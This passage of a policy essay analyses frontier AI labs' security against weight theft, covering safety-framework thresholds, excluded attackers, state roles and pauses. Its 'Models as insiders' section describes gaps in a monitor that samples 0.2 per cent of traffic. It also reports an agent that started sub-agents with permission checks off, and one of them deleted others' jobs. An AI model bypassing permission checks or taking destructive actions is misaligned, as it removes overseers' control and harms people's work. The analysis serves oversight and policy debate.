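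The number of serious flaws may also be inflated. Where both ratings were available, Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that highly. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Even if only half the flaws are serious, attackers can also find them before they are patched.

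Companies that fix their own code can move faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, its users patched more than 2,100 flaws. A frontier laboratory can do the same with the software it writes, but it also depends on software written by others. Anthropic says the open-source projects it scanned support much of its own infrastructure.

The defender also has to fix nearly everything, because the attacker may need only one flaw. Suppose a laboratory's systems contain 200 usable flaws, and an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding each one that remains. If the laboratory fixes 90 per cent of them, 20 remain, and the attacker has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it fixes 99 per cent, two remain and the chance falls to 19 per cent, so most of the benefit comes from fixing the last 20 flaws.

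This calculation is too pessimistic if both sides use the same model, because the remaining flaws are the ones the model tends to miss. A laboratory that searches first with the best available model therefore has an advantage, but it loses that advantage if it takes too long to fix the flaws or if an attacker gets a better model.

Many attackers don't need a software flaw. Most of the ShinyHunters break-ins began with stolen logins. Alongside faster patching, Anthropic recommends the familiar precautions of requiring a second proof of identity at login, using safer default settings and keeping thorough logs. These precautions cost little compared with an isolated datacenter, and they remain useful before a patch arrives.

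## What laboratories say they defend against, and who covers the rest

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how strong an attacker they must defeat, whereas a regulator decides this for each nuclear power plant. The companies publish part of their answer in safety frameworks, which call for stronger protection as models gain more dangerous abilities.

### Which abilities call for stronger protection

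METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds capability thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The table shows how these three treat two capabilities that matter for security. It uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, and the frameworks that the other two companies published in 2025. OpenAI's rules may have changed since, because on 18 November 2026 it published a new framework for a model's whole life cycle, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026).

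| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at hacking | No formal threshold | Protection before release at "High", and during development too at "Critical" | About SL2 |
| Automating AI research | Recommends about SL4 for the whole industry, promises less for itself | Same two levels | SL3 for a large speed-up, SL4 for full automation |
| If rivals protect less | May go ahead, but must explain why | May relax its rules, but must stay safer than the rival | May depend on what others adopt |

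Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, so a model that becomes much better at breaking into computers doesn't automatically get stronger protection against theft. thezvi finds this omission odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's latest risk assessment. In practice, Anthropic has acted as if it had such a threshold. As rud.is recounts, the company kept Mythos 5 from general release because of the model's hacking skill until it had built stronger safeguards. But those safeguards wouldn't restrain a thief who copied the weights.

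Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, by a measure that combines computing power with better methods, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold improvement in a year.

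A laboratory can't safely wait for the second sign before it starts building defenses, because by the time anyone has measured a doubled pace, the models are already improving much faster than the protection around them. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding alone may not meet the threshold, because the policy compares progress with the fastest sustained pace Anthropic has seen without much help from AI.

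### How much room for error

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, left a sixfold buffer between a model that passed its tests and one that would be dangerous. If a laboratory retests after every fourfold improvement, a model that barely passes one test would still be a factor of 1.5 short of the danger point at the next. That margin allows for tests that underestimate the model.

Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024, saying the science of testing was too immature to determine how large it should be. It now informally estimates how much better a model might soon become. But unreliable tests are a reason to want a larger buffer. A fixed number would have been somewhat arbitrary, but an informal estimate is easier to shrink when a release is due.

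Laboratories still tend to be cautious when the evidence is unclear. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). The same month, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low", even though it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. The new rating didn't by itself require any new protection.

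### Which attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic applies a set of protections called ASL-3 to its most capable models. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the attackers these protections are meant to stop from stealing weights. According to rud.is, they are criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Two kinds of attacker are out of scope:

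- sophisticated insiders
- state attackers who use new chains of zero-days

Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can yet stop these attackers.

The line between the two groups depends partly on who the attackers are and partly on what they can do. A criminal group is in scope, while a state with new zero-days is not. The report doesn't seem to classify a criminal group with new zero-days, although Anthropic has already caught a lone activist using Claude to exploit an undocumented flaw. If the weights are safe only from attackers who don't know of such flaws, AI can help criminals get past Anthropic's defences without a state's help.

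In May 2025, Anthropic widened the group of insiders its security policy did not aim to defend against. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the danger it was guarding against, help with making biological weapons, depended on many people having access to an unrestricted model. It thought such access was more likely to come from customers getting around the safeguards than from theft by one of the few employees able to steal the weights.

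That argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but weaker for a model whose theft would mainly help a rival state. The exclusion could also cover many people outside Anthropic if staff at its suppliers count as insiders. The timing is also suspicious, because Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect eight days after making it easier to meet. thezvi now expects any leading laboratory to adjust a threshold, or find some other way around it, when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects laboratories to act cautiously when a model is plainly dangerous but hasn't technically crossed a threshold.

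The August report lists ten protections for weights, including limits on outgoing data, a second person's approval for access, hardware security keys and a list of the only programs allowed to run. Six of the ten have caveats, but Anthropic removed these from the public version and didn't identify which six protections they apply to. This makes the weak points harder for attackers to find, but outsiders also can't tell whether, for example, the limit on outgoing data has a gap.

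Anthropic expects the problem to get harder for several reasons. It is adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies, and attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. A copier who can no longer train on Claude's answers also has more reason to steal the weights, so a laboratory that cracks down on distillation should expect to spend more on guarding its weights.

### Models as insiders

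The August report treats misaligned models as a separate threat, and Anthropic's main internal defence against them is monitoring. Its automated monitors search records of how staff and agents use its models. According to rud.is, one monitor checks 25 per cent of the consequential actions taken by common coding agents, but only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic in which models use tools. The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all took place in this other traffic.

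If each record has an independent 0.2 per cent chance of being checked, an agent that misbehaves in 100 records has an 82 per cent chance that the monitor checks none of them. Checking every record would be safer but would take much more computing power.

Some agents ran without any monitoring. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start more agents with permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have stopped the agent from skipping the permission checks, but monitoring still doesn't cover every employee.

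### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. In February 2026, version 3 replaced this commitment with two lists, one of steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of its rivals and one of steps it thinks the whole industry should take. The industry list is more demanding. For models that could automate AI research, it calls for security at roughly SL4 and controls that even the company's chief executive can't get around. For the same models, Anthropic itself promises research projects on extreme security, central records of AI development and outside review.

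Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused to improve its protections while others kept going, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research or influence policy. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Suppose, for example, that four laboratories have equally capable models, and each has a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year.

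| Who improves security | Chance that at least one laboratory loses its weights |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 34% |
| One laboratory cuts its own chance to 1 per cent | 28% |
| All four do so | 4% |

One laboratory can't solve the problem alone, but its effort lowers the total risk by more than six percentage points. That benefit disappears if a spy who fails at one laboratory succeeds at another, so Anthropic's argument is stronger when the attacker is a determined state than when it is an opportunist. The argument is also stronger for pausing than for improving security, because a company that stops training gives up its lead directly, while one that improves security can keep working, though more slowly.

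Anthropic did keep some conditional promises. They concern models that cross its threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| Every rival with such a model clearly has strong protection | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
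| A rival has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these promises clearly requires a delay when several companies are close together and at least one has weak protection, which is the situation the new policy was written for. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. If it justifies going ahead mainly by the risks other companies already impose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also explain how its protections compare with its competitors'.

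The promises also require good evidence about rivals, which is getting harder to find. In its August report, Anthropic revealed that it has an internal model more capable than Mythos 5 and has no plans to release it. Other companies may have similar models, so outsiders can't easily tell who is ahead. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common industry measure of ability based on perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A shared measure would help companies check when a conditional promise applies, but it wouldn't show how well a rival guards its weights.

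Anthropic's new policy relies on written arguments that risks are low, because the company found fixed lists of controls too rigid. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first test of this approach. The report covers both the risk Anthropic adds to what other companies already impose and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. METR's outside review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, found significant problems with the part on automated research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR could say so because it had received extra non-public material. thezvi, who began as a sceptic, came to value the reports because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts it could have withheld. A fixed list of controls would have been easier to enforce but might have revealed much less about what was going wrong.

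### At or just below SL3

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the RAND level meant to stop criminal syndicates. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, cites two people familiar with the matter as the source for the ratings. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not independently verify the report.

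Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, since outsiders cannot see many of the measures that separate RAND's levels. But outsiders would also miss internal failures, such as unmonitored agents, so the true level could be lower or higher than the rating.

The rating is close to Anthropic's own account of its security. Its August report excludes state attackers with new zero-days from the threats it defends against, which rules out SL4. The report also excludes sophisticated insiders, which alone could explain the "just below" rating, because RAND's third class of attacker includes insiders with valuable access. attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap* also judged frontier companies to be broadly at SL3, although it may have relied on some of the same information. The rating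 for OpenAI has less public support, since it rests mainly on the newspaper's sources and Rosen.

These accounts of the assessments don't include Google DeepMind. Its framework gives a target security level for each dangerous ability, but these targets don't show what the company has achieved.

### What the companies have changed

Anthropic reportedly reassigned about 150 engineers as part of its security push in 2026. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals, shows how its plans for the strongest protection have changed.

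In April it chose two ambitious security projects: a mock research environment with extreme security, and a way to prove which model had produced a given answer. In May it postponed the first phase by four and a half months to work on ordinary improvements across the company. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

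By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to measure how much the security would slow its staff. It did not focus on the physical protections that would go with them. It has begun adding some of the necessary controls to its working systems and plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. It has not published the loss in productivity, which is the figure other laboratories would most need to budget for the same change.

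The second project produced a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights, which could expose an attacker who had secretly replaced or altered a model. Anthropic also began signing all internal traffic between its models and their users to detect tampering. The signing system has caught one harmless error so far.

Choosing ordinary improvements first makes sense if most attackers still get in through ordinary gaps. But Anthropic aims to finish a strong majority of these improvements by 1 July 2027, and it thinks its models could plausibly automate AI research as soon as early 2027. For models that can do that, it recommends roughly SL4, which is more protection than these improvements are meant to provide. If both dates hold, Anthropic would have such models several months before it finished even these improvements, and would have to delay the models or accept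 weaker security than it recommends.

OpenAI has recommended independent layers of control since the July break-ins, and in the summer it began to assess the risks of training and using models internally, as InfoQ notes. In October, an outside review found gaps in how OpenAI had monitored its own agents. The layered controls and risk assessments mainly address models already inside the laboratory, and would do less against a foreign agency that bribed an administrator or tampered with a shipment of chips.

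### What a government could add

Nobody has clearly taken responsibility for defending against the attackers whom the AI companies leave out. In nuclear security, the operator must defend against a defined attacker, and the state is supposed to deal with anything stronger. In their frameworks, AI companies limit what they promise, but those frameworks can't oblige a government to deal with the remaining attackers.

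Sharing intelligence with AI companies is probably the cheapest way to help them. Rosen wants them to have access to classified threat assessments and specialist expertise, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026).

The hypothetical laboratory from the decision models gives a rough idea of what such information is worth. If the laboratory knew in advance which attacker it would face, it could always choose the cheapest protection against that attacker.

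| Odds of criminal / state / stronger | Best choice without intelligence | With perfect intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 70 / 25 / 5 per cent | $14.2 million | $12.0 million |
| 40 / 30 / 30 per cent | $28.9 million | $24.9 million |

Even perfect intelligence saves only about 15 per cent, because knowing that the strongest attacker is coming doesn't stop it. Warnings would help more if they arrived early enough for the laboratory to build new defences, or if the government also supplied protection that the laboratory couldn't buy. Closer ties with the government also have drawbacks, because classified advice is difficult for the public to check and may be hard to share with a workforce that includes many foreign engineers.

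### Binding standards

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the laboratories spend too little on security given how serious they say the risks are, and that the government should require them to do much more. A binding standard would make companies pay for protection that mainly benefits other people, and would assure each company that its domestic rivals were bearing similar costs. Anthropic accepts much of this in its policy, which says outside bodies should ideally decide which companies must argue for their systems' safety and whether the arguments are good enough.

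The technology investor David Sacks accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. Critics of licensing also fear regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei* that many industries thrive under safety regulation and that licensing doesn't have to lead to capture.

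Regulatory capture is a concern because the leading companies know the most about the subject and can best afford to comply. A standard that applied only to the most capable models would spare most small firms. It would still burden a newcomer trying to catch up, but a newcomer with a frontier model and weak security would be an obvious target for theft.

Deciding what a standard should say is harder. Inspectors can easily check a list of required controls, but the list goes out of date quickly, and the nuclear industry took about three years to finish a round of improvements. A requirement to argue that the risk is low adapts better, but METR's review shows that a company can publish such an argument without showing that the risk is low. Regulators could instead require results, for example that a red team of a stated strength fails to copy a dummy set of weights, but they would have to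 raise the red team's strength with each generation of AI models.

National rules also apply only within a country's borders, and a federal rule could weaken protection by overriding stricter state laws. In its legislative proposals, Anthropic argues that Congress should override state law only if it passes rules at least as strict as the strongest measures the company recommends.

### Sites run with the state

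The largest proposal is Nevo's sprint towards SL5, in which the government would own highly secure sites and run them with private partners. The state can vet staff against secret records and call on armed forces, neither of which a company can do.

The proposal would cost tens of billions of dollars and slow research. Rosen says stronger protection means isolating systems from outside networks, controlling supply chains more tightly and restricting what employees can access, all of which could slow model development. Nevo's small pilot sites would help measure this slowdown before the government committed to the rest.

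A more serious objection is that a government could abuse its ownership of the buildings where companies keep their best models. It could cut off a company it disliked, favour another, or take the models for its own use. The secrecy that keeps spies out would also make such abuses harder for journalists, courts and legislators to discover. Requiring both the company and the government to approve critical operations would limit what either could do alone, but the government could change the law that gives the company its veto.

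Putting several companies' models in sites of the same design would also create a new risk, because one flaw in that design could expose them all. Using separate locations and equipment from different manufacturers would reduce this risk but cost more.

These objections are weaker for a programme that covers a small number of unreleased models than for one that covers the whole industry. A state-run site is much easier to justify for a model that could automate AI research than for one already on sale, and a small programme would leave most computing power in private hands.

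### Slowing down until protection catches up

A laboratory can also delay training a model or using it to develop others. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its newest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards. He also proposed a compulsory waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend, before companies could use a much more capable model to improve future ones. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models.

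| Measure | Length | Share of the six months planned for switching on SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own waiting period | 14 days | 8% |
| Delay to the next training run | At least 42 days | At least 23% |
| Proposed compulsory period | 60 to 90 days | 33 to 49% |

None of these delays gives a laboratory enough time to move from ordinary security to SL5, even if it has already built the parts that take longest. Delaying training means there is no new model to steal, while a waiting period after training limits how fast a model can help build its successor but leaves finished weights that still need guarding during that time.

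If one company pauses, outside attackers can still improve by using other companies' models. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about 23 per cent in six weeks. A laboratory therefore gains from a delay only if its security improves faster than that or the delay gives it time to finish a particular protection, such as a cap on outgoing data.

The public reaction was mostly hostile. InfoQ quotes users who hoped Google would crush both companies, and one who accused them of using fear to become federally protected monopolies. The suspicion is reasonable, since both companies would benefit if their competitors slowed down, but it doesn't show that the proposal is wrong. A company that delays its own training before others agree to is at least giving something up for its position. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026)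 wrote in September that the major laboratories rarely agreed on something so critical, but that other forces were still pushing them to speed up.

Anthropic's policy would base the required level of security on the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible safety regime, so members would not have to treat one another as threats. If the most capable states joined, SL4 might be enough where SL5 would otherwise be necessary. But a state can sign an agreement and keep spying, and a theft by an intelligence agency may stay hidden for years. A laboratory that lowered its defences because of such an agreement would need a way to detect members that broke it.
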